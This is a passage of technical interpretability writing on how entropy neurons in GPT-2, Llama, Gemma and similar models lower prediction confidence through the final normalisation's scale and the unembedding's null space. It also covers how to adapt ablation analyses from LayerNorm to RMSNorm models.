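The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. With so many more outputs than inputs, one would expect every input direction to affect the logits. If the matrix's entries were independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would be about 78% of its largest.

Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of the trained model's unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755. The unembedding therefore maps about a dozen directions almost to zero, and these form its effective null space. The output vectors of all six entropy neurons lie almost entirely in this space.

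To check whether the null space could identify such neurons by itself, they computed the share of each output vector's length that lies in it:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the directions for the $k$ smallest singular values, with $k = 12$ for GPT-2 Small. If $\rho$ is 1, $w$ lies entirely in the null space, while a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect pass through the scale. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because $\rho$ is computed from the weights alone and that share is measured by running the model on text.

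If the neurons act through the scale, it also makes sense that their output vectors are long. By the formula for perpendicular writes, a write half as long as the rest of the stream reduces every logit by only about 11%, so a neuron with a short output vector would have almost no influence.

The origin of the null space is less clear. Because it limits what the unembedding can express, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that training creates it for the neurons to use. Another possible cause is dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations during training. When the researchers compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in dropout, the unembedding's smallest ten or so singular values were much lower in the version that used it. The null space could therefore be partly a by-product of training that the neurons then use. Attention and MLP layers have their own weights, so they may still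 read from the null-space directions.

### Eleven usable directions, not twelve

Only $Pw$, the zero-mean part of an entropy neuron's output vector $w$, can change the LayerNorm scale in GPT-2, so $w$ cannot lie entirely along the uniform direction.

A neuron that wrote only along the uniform direction would also have the puzzling combination of large weights and no effect on the logits, but its total effect would be zero. The six neurons have sizeable total effects, so they must write something that centring does not remove.

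The uniform direction is still one of the twelve in $V_0$ if the analyst centred the unembedding over the stream's coordinates after merging the gain into it. Without that centring, the unembedding's response to the uniform direction may not be small.

In their appendix on weight preparation, Stolfo and colleagues write out this centring for the MLP's input weights. For the unembedding, they write out only a separate step, centring over the vocabulary, which doesn't make the uniform direction null.

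Stolfo and colleagues used the TransformerLens library. By default, a later version of its code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, subtracts the mean over the stream's coordinates from every token's unembedding vector whenever it merges a LayerNorm into the weights. Unless Stolfo and colleagues changed the default or the earlier version behaved differently, one of the twelve directions is the uniform one, which leaves GPT-2 Small with eleven directions in this space that can change the scale.

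The error does not affect their results, because they also centred the MLP's output vectors. No $w$ therefore has a uniform component, and $\rho$ is the same whether or not $V_0$ includes the uniform direction. If they had centred only the unembedding, a neuron whose output vector lay mostly along the uniform direction would have a high $\rho$ and look like an entropy neuron, even though writing along that direction cannot change the scale.

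### What neuron 11.2378 does

A larger scale reduces the model's confidence, which raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is wrong. In the three-token example above, the neuron's activity raises the loss by 0.07 if the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.43 if the second is. If one of those two tokens is always correct, the neuron lowers the average loss as long as the second is correct more than about 14% of the time.

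Neuron 11.2378 follows this pattern on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to the average whenever it rose higher. Clipping slightly reduced the loss on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted well, but greatly increased it on some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

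The effect was largest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a sequence of 200. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking up what followed it the first time, so both its loss and its entropy fall sharply. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially between the two copies. When they clipped neuron 11.2378's activation to its average from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to a further 70%.

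That percentage is relative to an entropy that was already low, and text rarely repeats 100 tokens exactly. They therefore repeated the test on 1,000 natural passages in which the same six-token phrase occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect of the six, but clipping reduced entropy by at most 20%.

The neuron's response to repetition depends on induction heads earlier in the model, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues effectively switched off the strongest induction head in GPT-2 Small by forcing it to attend only to the first token. This reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 during the second copy from about 9 to about 4.

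When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average does not indicate which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal appears to reach the neuron mostly through other layers rather than directly from the head. The change in scale is therefore unlikely to be an accident, because the model raises the scale under a specific condition, and doing so then protects against serious errors.

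Not all six neurons lower confidence. The activations of 11.584 and 11.2123 normally increase during the second copy, but clipping them there slightly raised the entropy. If these neurons also act through the scale, their output must cancel something already in the stream. They could be a small natural example of strengthening signals by cancelling a standing component, but Stolfo and colleagues did not measure whether the scale falls when these neurons are active.

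The bias of the final LayerNorm may also affect the prediction when confidence drops. This bias favours common words in GPT-2 Small, so raising the scale should move the prediction towards the overall word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons in this model greatly changed the distance between the prediction and the token frequencies. The change was even larger than for a separate group of neurons that alter this distance by acting directly on the logits. This is consistent with the expected role of the bias but is weak evidence for it, because flattening a confident prediction tends to bring it closer to any broad distribution.

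### Removing the scale from GPT-2

If entropy neurons work through the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues tested this by making every LayerNorm divide by a constant instead of the standard deviation. Each constant was the average standard deviation at that point in the model. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText. They kept the mean subtraction, so the uniform direction still has no effect and the models differ from ordinary GPT-2 only in the divisor.

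The models performed only slightly worse after this change. GPT-2 Medium without a variable scale reached a loss of 2.764 on held-out OpenWebText, compared with 2.739 for a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms.

Baroni and colleagues then looked for entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, the control and the one with fixed divisors. The same three neurons ranked highest in each version. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and measured the change in loss.

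| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Effect of ablating the three neurons on the loss |
|---|---|
| Original | Clear increase, largest for neuron 3144 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Much smaller change |
| Fine-tuned with fixed divisors | No change |

As the mechanism predicts, ablating the neurons has no effect in the last version. This also nearly follows mathematically from the earlier results. With a fixed divisor, an ordinary ablation is the same as a frozen-scale ablation, so a neuron that the unembedding doesn't read can't affect the loss. The experiment additionally shows that these neurons did not acquire another function during 500 steps of fine-tuning. In the control, fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons considerably, so fixing the divisors does not account for the whole difference from the original model.

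The new models are overconfident, as we would expect if they had lost a way to lower their confidence. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.035).

Baroni and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.0019 for the original model, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The interval does not contain the estimate, so 0.0019 is probably a misprint for 0.019. If so, the calibration error rose by a factor of about 1.8, rather than the factor of 18 calculated from the printed numbers.

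It is uncertain how much of this overconfidence comes from the entropy neurons. These figures compare the new model with the original rather than the control, so they include any effect of fine-tuning itself. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for the neurons to be the only cause, and suggest that attention and MLP layers may also work poorly on inputs of varying length. The 2026 conference slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, still list the cause as an open question.

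A variable scale also limits confidence independently of entropy neurons. LayerNorm's output has a fixed length before the gain, so the logits cannot exceed a certain size, however long the residual stream vector becomes. A fixed divisor removes that limit. The version of GPT-2 XL with fixed divisors had an average loss of 130 on 10,000 sequences sampled from the Pile, a large collection of texts, compared with 2.44 for the original.

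The median loss was nearly unchanged, at 1.09 compared with 1.01. Only three sequences caused the high average, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. In each, the high losses began at a character, such as a tab, that did not appear in that position in the fine-tuning text. Removing the variable scale therefore disables the entropy neurons and removes a ceiling on the logits, and either effect could make a model overconfident.

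### Self-repair through the scale

The scale can also change the effect of ablating components other than entropy neurons. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced an attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. The logit of the correct token often fell by less than the head had contributed to it. They call the difference self-repair, and observed it in later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models.

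Part of the explanation is that later layers change their output after the ablation. But Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair remains when one holds all later heads and MLP layers fixed and lets only the normalisation respond. Let $S$ be the final scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit $\ell$, measured at the original scale. With everything else fixed and biases aside, the new logit is $(S/S')(\ell + \Delta)$, so the change in the logit is

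$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating the head removes that contribution and lowers the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's share.

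The scale falls because other components often promote the same token as a useful head, so the head's output tends to point in the same general direction as the rest of the stream. If a head's output is 3% as long as the rest of the stream and points in exactly the same direction, removing it shortens the stream by about 3%. If the output is perpendicular to the rest, removing it shortens the stream by only about 0.05%.

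Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct logit. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used the head's average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They estimate that the scale accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The other 70% or so would then come from later components, including MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write.

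The formula also describes an entropy neuron with no direct effect on the logits. Its $\Delta$ is zero, so only the first term remains, and the neuron acts entirely by changing the scale that multiplies every logit. Removing an attention head also changes this scale, which partly offsets the loss of the head's direct contribution to the logits.

A frozen-scale ablation distinguishes the head from an entropy neuron. In the numerical example, removing the head changes the logit by 0.21, or by 0.5 if the scale is frozen, so the ratio $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, computed on the logit instead of the loss, is about $-1.4$. An entropy neuron that changed the scale by the same 2% would have a total effect of 0.30 on that logit and no direct effect, which gives a ratio of 1. Measuring only the change in scale would not distinguish them, because it is 2% in both cases.

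## Applying the GPT-2 analysis to RMSNorm models

Entropy neurons also occur in models with RMSNorm, and the way they change the scale doesn't depend on mean subtraction. But some of the calculations that researchers used to find these neurons in GPT-2 assume LayerNorm, so an analyst has to change them for RMSNorm models.

### Entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in five model families. Two of their models, LLaMA2 7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, use RMSNorm. For each neuron in the last MLP layer, they computed how much of its output vector lies in the 1% of directions with the smallest singular values of the unembedding (about 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B). In every model, a small group of neurons wrote mostly into these directions.

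In LLaMA2 7B, ablating such neurons changed the entropy of the prediction but rarely the top token. The strongest of them, neuron 31.3228, behaves like neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. When Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation to its average, entropy fell. The loss fell where the model's prediction was correct and rose where it was wrong.

The share of these neurons' effect that passes through the scale varies between models, but not with the type of normalisation.

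| | About 80% through the scale | About 30–40% through the scale |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B |
| RMSNorm | LLaMA2 7B | Gemma 2B |

Something other than the type of normalisation must explain the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia, which both use LayerNorm, and the gap between LLaMA2 and Gemma, which both use RMSNorm. With only five families, however, a smaller effect of normalisation could go unnoticed. The figures are also rough, as Stolfo and colleagues used 7,680 tokens for LLaMA2 and Gemma, compared with 25,600 for GPT-2 Small. The share is one minus a ratio of two average absolute changes in loss, so it does not divide the effect into two parts that add up to the whole.

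Baroni and colleagues fixed every divisor in GPT-2, but no one seems to have repeated the experiment on an RMSNorm model. For LLaMA2 and Gemma, the evidence that the scale is responsible comes from frozen-scale ablations and from the weights.

### Dropout and other differences between the models

The five families differ in width, vocabulary, training data and MLP design, any of which could affect the share. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes, because randomly zeroing entries of the residual stream favours storing the same information in several entries. They expected this redundancy to make parts of the unembedding nearly dependent on each other, so that it would map some directions to almost zero.

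Their comparison of Pythia-160M with and without dropout fits this explanation, since the version with dropout had lower singular values overall, especially among the smallest. Both versions use LayerNorm, so a model's null space can change considerably without any change in normalisation.

Stolfo and colleagues compared only the unembeddings, and did not report whether the version with dropout has more entropy neurons or whether more of their effect passes through the scale. LLaMA2 also fits the dropout explanation poorly, because Meta's published training settings for Llama 2 do not mention dropout, yet about 80% of its entropy neurons' effect passes through the scale. Dropout may encourage entropy neurons without being necessary for them.

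To measure angles to the uniform direction, researchers trained pairs of GPT-2-style models that differ only in normalisation. Looking for entropy neurons in these pairs would allow a cleaner comparison, but no one seems to have done so.

### Copying from the context

Later studies include newer RMSNorm models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons stop models from copying false statements. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then repeats the beginning of the sentence for the model to complete. The model can copy the false answer from the context, give the answer it learned in training, or produce something else. They replaced the activations of 6 to 14 entropy neurons with averages and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of neurons.

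| Model | Normalisation | Size of null space | Answers that changed type | "Something else" answers that became copies | Same for random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 40 of 768 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 48 of 2,048 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | LayerNorm | 48 of 2,048 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 96 of 4,096 | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
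| Mistral-7B | RMSNorm | 96 of 4,096 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In Mistral-7B, the ablation instead turned 2.2% of the answers learned in training into copies, compared with 0.6% for random neurons. The effects are small in every model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons' influence ranks in the top 1% relative to random sets across models, but in their figures Mistral-7B is at the 91st percentile and Pythia-1.4B is between the 92nd and 93rd.

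The null-space sizes are a poor basis for comparing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Tighidet and colleagues say that they start each null space at a sharp drop in the singular values, but in four of the five models the null space is exactly the same fraction of the width, 2.34%. For GPT-2 Small they use 40 directions, whereas Stolfo and colleagues used 12. The sizes probably depend as much on the choice of cut-off as on the models.

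The two RMSNorm results also cannot come from scale gating alone. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have no bias in the final normalisation or the unembedding, so changing the final scale does not change which token is on top. Apart from rounding errors, an answer can change only if the neurons also affect some logits more than others. In the LayerNorm models, the bias allows a change in scale to reorder the logits. A frozen-scale ablation would separate the effect of the scale from the neurons' direct effect on the logits, but Tighidet and colleagues did not run one.

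Larger interventions make the direct route more visible. Setting the activations in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above average changed the type of 99.5% of the answers. We would expect this from very long writes if the unembedding weakly reads the neurons' output.

### Entropy neurons after post-training

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which often changes the model's confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons explain this change. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which all use RMSNorm. They took the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors in each version's last MLP layer, then selected the ten of these whose output varied least across the logits.

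In each pair, at least eight of the ten neurons were the same, and their weights were nearly unchanged. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. Comparing weights is not enough to support this conclusion, because a neuron's effect also depends on its activation, and post-training could change the earlier layers that drive the neuron while leaving its output vector alone. Measuring activations and frozen-scale effects in both versions would show whether entropy neurons contribute to the difference.

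The two 2025 studies may also have selected different kinds of neuron. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they are longer, so they dropped length as a criterion. Du and colleagues first discard the three quarters of neurons with the shortest output vectors, so they may have excluded neurons of this kind in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

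The length of a neuron's output vector $w_j$ is a weaker clue in Llama models, because in their gated MLPs one of the two factors in the neuron's activation $n_j$ is $u_j \cdot y$, where $y$ is the normalised stream. Doubling $u_j$ doubles the activation, and halving $w_j$ then restores the original output, so two models can compute the same function with output vectors of different lengths. Weight decay limits this freedom by favouring similar lengths for $u_j$ and $w_j$, but it is still better to measure the length of the neuron's output, $|n_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$, on real text.

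### Whether the original procedure works with RMSNorm

Stolfo and colleagues write in a footnote that LLaMA's use of RMSNorm does not affect their procedure. They are right about the idea, because an analyst can replace an activation with its average and hold the scale fixed under either LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

The paper's formulas, however, are for LayerNorm. Its direct-effect formula subtracts the mean of the ablated stream and divides by the standard deviation, but LLaMA2 does neither. Its appendix also justifies centring the MLP's input and output weights on the grounds that every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which is false for LLaMA2 and Gemma. Tighidet and colleagues repeat this justification, although two of their five models use RMSNorm.

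The numerical error is probably tiny. At the average angle of 89.47 degrees for Llama-2-7B, the mean of the stream is about 0.9% of its root mean square, and the standard deviation is only 0.004% smaller than the root mean square. A random output vector with 4,096 entries typically has a uniform component of 1.6% of its length, so centring shortens it by about 0.01%. Subtracting the mean only in the ablated run would also tend to exaggerate the direct effect, which makes a neuron look less like an entropy neuron. So even if the code contains this mistake, the results for LLaMA2 don't depend on it.

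Mistakenly centring the writers in an RMSNorm model would matter for a neuron that writes mainly along the uniform direction. It would remove most of that neuron's output from the analysis, so the analyst could not find the one kind of gate that RMSNorm allows and LayerNorm does not.

### Adapting the procedure

The first change is to prepare the weights without centring the readers or writers over the stream's coordinates, because centring would delete content that an RMSNorm model can use. The analyst should also merge the gain into each reader, replacing $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$.

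Some models store their gains in a form that makes it easy to merge them incorrectly. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents that in Gemma-style RMSNorm the program must add 1.0 to the stored gain, so stored values of 0, 0.5 and −0.5 stand for gains of 1, 1.5 and 0.5. An analyst who forgets the offset would multiply the first coordinate by zero and find a false null space, because the unembedding would appear to ignore that coordinate. The format may not be unique to Gemma. Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, recommend storing gains near zero because weight decay then pulls them towards a sensible value, and report that Qwen's developers adopted one of the ideas in their post.

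The second change is to freeze the root mean square in place of the standard deviation. The direct effect of a neuron becomes

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,\mathcal{L}\left(W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\right)\right) - \mathcal{L}\left(W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x'}{\text{RMS}(x)}\right)\right)\right|$$

where $x$ is the original stream and $x'$ the stream after the ablation. If the second term used the standard deviation of $x$, a neuron that writes nothing at all would seem to have a direct effect, because the two terms would divide the same stream by different numbers.

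With LayerNorm, an analyst also has to choose whether to freeze the mean, a choice that doesn't arise with RMSNorm because it subtracts no mean. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares both options in GPT-2 Small while searching for backup attention heads, which contribute more when other heads are ablated. The search was scored on how well it separated known backups from other heads, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.941 without freezing, 0.983 with the scale frozen, and 0.978 with both the scale and the mean frozen. With the scale frozen, the backups kept 81% of their extra contribution, so about a fifth of it depended on the scale.

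The third change is to stop expecting a singular value of exactly zero. In GPT-2, the centred unembedding always has one, which belongs to the uniform direction. An RMSNorm model has no built-in zero, so any very small singular values result from training, and all their directions can change the scale. If a Llama model's unembedding has a singular value of zero along the uniform direction, the most likely explanation is that the software centred its rows. The uniform direction would then appear to affect the prediction only through the scale, even if it has a strong direct effect on the logits in the actual model.

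With RMSNorm, the analyst should still centre the unembedding over the vocabulary, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

Gemma 2 is a partial exception, because it passes its final logits through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30. For logits of 20 and 10, the gap after capping is about 7.8. Adding 5 to both reduces this gap to 6.6, so the added constant does affect the prediction.

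Finally, the analyst should measure the full lengths of the stream and of each neuron's output vector, without centring first, because the uniform component counts towards RMSNorm's scale as much as any other. The same applies to both lengths in the ratio $\rho$, the fraction of the output vector's length that lies in the null space.

Another option is to rewrite the model and leave the procedure unchanged. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models by converting each into an equivalent LayerNorm model with one extra coordinate. The uniform direction of the wider stream is new, and the stream never has a component along it, so centring the converted weights is harmless. For LayerNorm models such as Pythia-1B, the paper removes the uniform direction and analyses the remaining 2,047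 dimensions. As its title indicates, the paper also reports that the directions to which the unembedding is least sensitive matter more for prediction than the term "null space" suggests.

### What centring a writer does to the result

The four-dimensional stream $(3, -1, -1, -1)$ can show how large the error is when a neuron does use the uniform direction. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm with all gains equal to one. One neuron writes $(1, 1, 5, -3)$, which has mean 1, so centring turns it into $(0, 0, 4, -4)$. A second neuron writes $(4, 4, 5, 3)$, which centring turns into $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. The table gives the input to two readers in the actual model and in the model with centred weights.

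| Neuron's output | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), actual | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), centred | Reader (1, 1, 0, 0), actual | Reader (1, 1, 0, 0), centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.309 | 2.309 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| (1, 1, 5, −3) | 1.155 | 1.206 | 1.155 | 0.603 |
| (4, 4, 5, 3) | 0.906 | 2.138 | 2.265 | 1.069 |

The reader $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ is orthogonal to both neurons' output weights, so the neurons affect its signal only through the scale. Centring hardly matters for the first neuron, because the uniform component makes up only a ninth of its squared length. The second neuron weakens the signal by 61%, but calculating the effect from centred weights gives only 7%, because centring reduces the neuron's length from 8.12 to 1.41.

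The reader $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ does read the uniform direction, so centring removes part of its input as well as changing the scale. The first neuron's error is also large, since the neuron seems to halve the reader's input but actually leaves it unchanged.

Many researchers leave this preparation to TransformerLens, the library that Stolfo and colleagues used. According to the documentation for its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, the function for merging LayerNorm into the weights also works for RMSNorm if the user switches off the options for merging biases and centring readers. The entry for centring writers has no such warning, and the function that applies all the steps in order centres writers by default. The code may still skip this step for RMSNorm models, so an analyst should check. If every column of a writer has a mean of zero, to within rounding error, the software has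 probably centred it.

The risk is lower in version 3 of TransformerLens, which keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. By default, that mode centres the weights that write to the residual stream. For an RMSNorm model, it is safest to load the original weights and merge only the gain into the weights that follow it.

The final normalisation is worth checking separately, because entropy neurons act through it. TransformerLens has a setting for models that use LayerNorm in their blocks and RMSNorm at the end. In these models, the uniform direction has no effect inside the blocks but can still change the scale of the logits.

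### Models that normalise a layer's output

The analysis needs a further change for Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, because they normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), both apply RMSNorm, with a gain, to the outputs of their attention and MLP layers. Gemma 2 also normalises the inputs, while OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalise only the outputs.

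Write $m = \sum_j n_j w_j$ for the combined output of all the neurons in an MLP layer. What reaches the stream is

$$\gamma_{\text{out}} \odot \frac{m}{\text{RMS}(m)}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ is the gain of the output normalisation. Doubling every output vector doubles both $m$ and its root mean square, so the result stays the same. In Gemma 2, the absolute length of the output vectors therefore has no effect on the prediction, so a long vector is not the clue that it is in GPT-2. Only a neuron's length relative to the others matters, together with the gain.

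An entropy neuron may fail to raise the final scale even if it writes a relatively long vector. For example, if the other neurons in the last layer produce an output of length 3 and the entropy neuron writes at right angles to it, output normalisation with equal gains still gives the total a length of 10, however long the entropy neuron's vector is.

| Entropy neuron's raw output | Total length without output normalisation | Total length with it | Entropy neuron's part | Other neurons' part |
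|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 10 | 9.4 | 3.5 |

Without output normalisation, a more active neuron lengthens the vector its layer adds to the residual stream, which raises the final scale. Output normalisation fixes the length of that vector, so if the vector is perpendicular to the stream, the final scale doesn't change. The neuron can still lower confidence by shrinking what the other neurons in its layer contribute to the logits, but it doesn't shrink the contributions of earlier layers.

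The gain can restore some of the original mechanism. If $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ is three times as large on the coordinates that the entropy neuron writes to as on the others, the layer's output can grow up to threefold as the neuron's contribution comes to dominate it. The relevant vector to compare with the unembedding's null space is therefore the neuron's effective output vector, $\gamma_{\text{out}} \odot w$.

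The ablation also needs to change, because removing one neuron alters both the scale of the layer's output and the scale of the final stream. Freezing the output scale while letting the final stream's scale vary isolates the kind of gating seen in GPT-2. Doing the reverse shows how much the neuron suppresses its neighbours.

Because OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, unread content in the residual stream does not weaken the inputs to those layers. It can still scale down the logits through the final normalisation before the unembedding. None of the 2024 and 2025 results on entropy neurons above involve a model with output normalisation. Gemma 2B is a first-generation Gemma model, not a Gemma 2 model.

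### A test for a gate along the uniform direction

The adapted procedure can find neurons that write along the uniform direction, but a gate could also come from the embeddings or from many small writes that add up. A more direct test is to measure how strongly the unembedding reads the uniform direction, then remove the residual stream's component along that direction only when computing the scale.

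For the first part, let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the vocabulary mean from each column of the unembedding, and let $G = \text{diag}(\gamma)$. The strength of the response to the uniform direction, relative to a typical direction, is

$$R = \frac{\lVert C W_U \gamma \rVert}{\lVert C W_U G \rVert_F}$$

The denominator is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $R$ is about 1 if the unembedding reads the uniform direction as strongly as it reads an average direction, and zero if the uniform direction is an exact gate. Computing $R$ for a whole model takes one matrix multiplication and doesn't require running the model on text.

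The second part uses the identity $\text{RMS}(x)^2 = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma$ instead of the root mean square removes the uniform component from the scale but leaves it in the vector passed to the unembedding. Centring the vector but still dividing by the original root mean square does the opposite. Centring the vector and dividing by $\sigma$ gives LayerNorm. The table shows all four versions for the stream $(6, 2, 2, 2)$, which has a mean of 3.

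| Vector | Divisor | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0) | Reader (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | root mean square | 1.155 | 2.309 |
| original | standard deviation | 2.309 | 4.619 |
| centred | root mean square | 1.155 | 0.577 |
| centred | standard deviation | 2.309 | 1.155 |

For the reader $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, only the divisor matters, as it should for a gate. For the reader $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, centring the vector also changes the result, because that reader uses the uniform component as content. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm would combine the effect of changing the divisor with the effect of centring the vector.

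If the model has no logit bias or logit capping, removing the uniform component from the final scale multiplies every logit by $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the residual stream and the uniform direction. An analyst can therefore compute the new loss and entropy from the original logits and the angle. The average angles in the two Llama models are so close to 90 degrees that this test will almost certainly show no useful gating on ordinary tokens. It is more informative for first tokens and delimiters, where the angles are still unknown.

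A constant uniform component also raises the scale, so a large change would not prove that the model adjusts the gate to the text. To test for this adjustment, the analyst can replace $\mu^2$ with its average over many tokens and keep each token's own $\sigma^2$. If the loss stays the same, the component acts as a fixed setting, but if the loss rises, the variation in $\mu^2$ between tokens is useful to the model.

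The same test on other directions provides a control. An analyst can compute the scale without the stream's component in the unembedding's null space, again leaving the vector itself unchanged, and compare the change in loss with the changes for the uniform direction and for random directions. In earlier layers, changing the scale does more than rescale the logits, so the analyst has to change it in one normalisation layer at a time and run the rest of the model.

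## Very large activations as a way to set the scale

Entropy neurons change the scale at the end of the network. In the middle layers, the obvious candidates for setting it are a few residual-stream coordinates that become enormous on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry that is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times as large as the median entry. In Llama-2-7B, these occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade. The largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is about 0.2. GPT-2 also has massive activations, on the first token, so they occur with LayerNorm as well as RMSNorm.

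### A nearly constant vector

On a token with massive activations, those few coordinates determine the scale almost by themselves. Across 100 sequences, the two in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. If the other 4,094 entries were zero, the root mean square would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

Before applying the gain, RMSNorm turns the two values into about 55.1 and −32.5, and an entry of 0.2 into 0.004. If the other entries had a root mean square of 0.5, the massive activations would make their normalised values about 93 times smaller.

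The normalised vector is also nearly the same on every such token. The two values had standard deviations of 141 and 83 across sequences, each 5.5% of the average. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive coordinates keep almost fixed ratios to one another, so their normalised values vary even less. In Llama-2-7B, the streams of these tokens point in different directions before the massive activations appear and have cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

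The values come from one or two early layers, usually MLPs. In these layers, the two weight vectors of certain gated units point almost the same way, so the product that each unit computes grows with the square of one response. For a massive coordinate $k$, the layer writes approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot y)^2$$

where $y$ is the normalised stream, $s$ is a direction that all the massive coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Near the end of the network, other layers write the opposite values and cancel them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether massive activations appear. Both descriptions could hold if $s$ lies mostly along that coordinate.

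Almost any token triggers this response if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models, and found massive activations for at least 98% of them. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to that token's normalised residual stream in every text.

The exact size of a massive activation carries almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama-2-7B with their averages, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText stayed at 5.47. When they set the activations to zero instead, perplexity became infinite. A massive activation therefore acts as a gate that is either present or absent on a token, and its strength hardly varies.

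### How little centring changes

When one coordinate dominates a vector, mean-centring barely changes the scale. A vector with a single non-zero entry has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the uniform direction, so centring removes $1/d$ of its squared length. That is 0.13% at GPT-2 Small's width of 768, and 0.024% at Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096. LayerNorm's scale is therefore only 0.065% smaller than RMSNorm's at GPT-2 Small's width, and 0.012% smaller at Llama-2-7B's.

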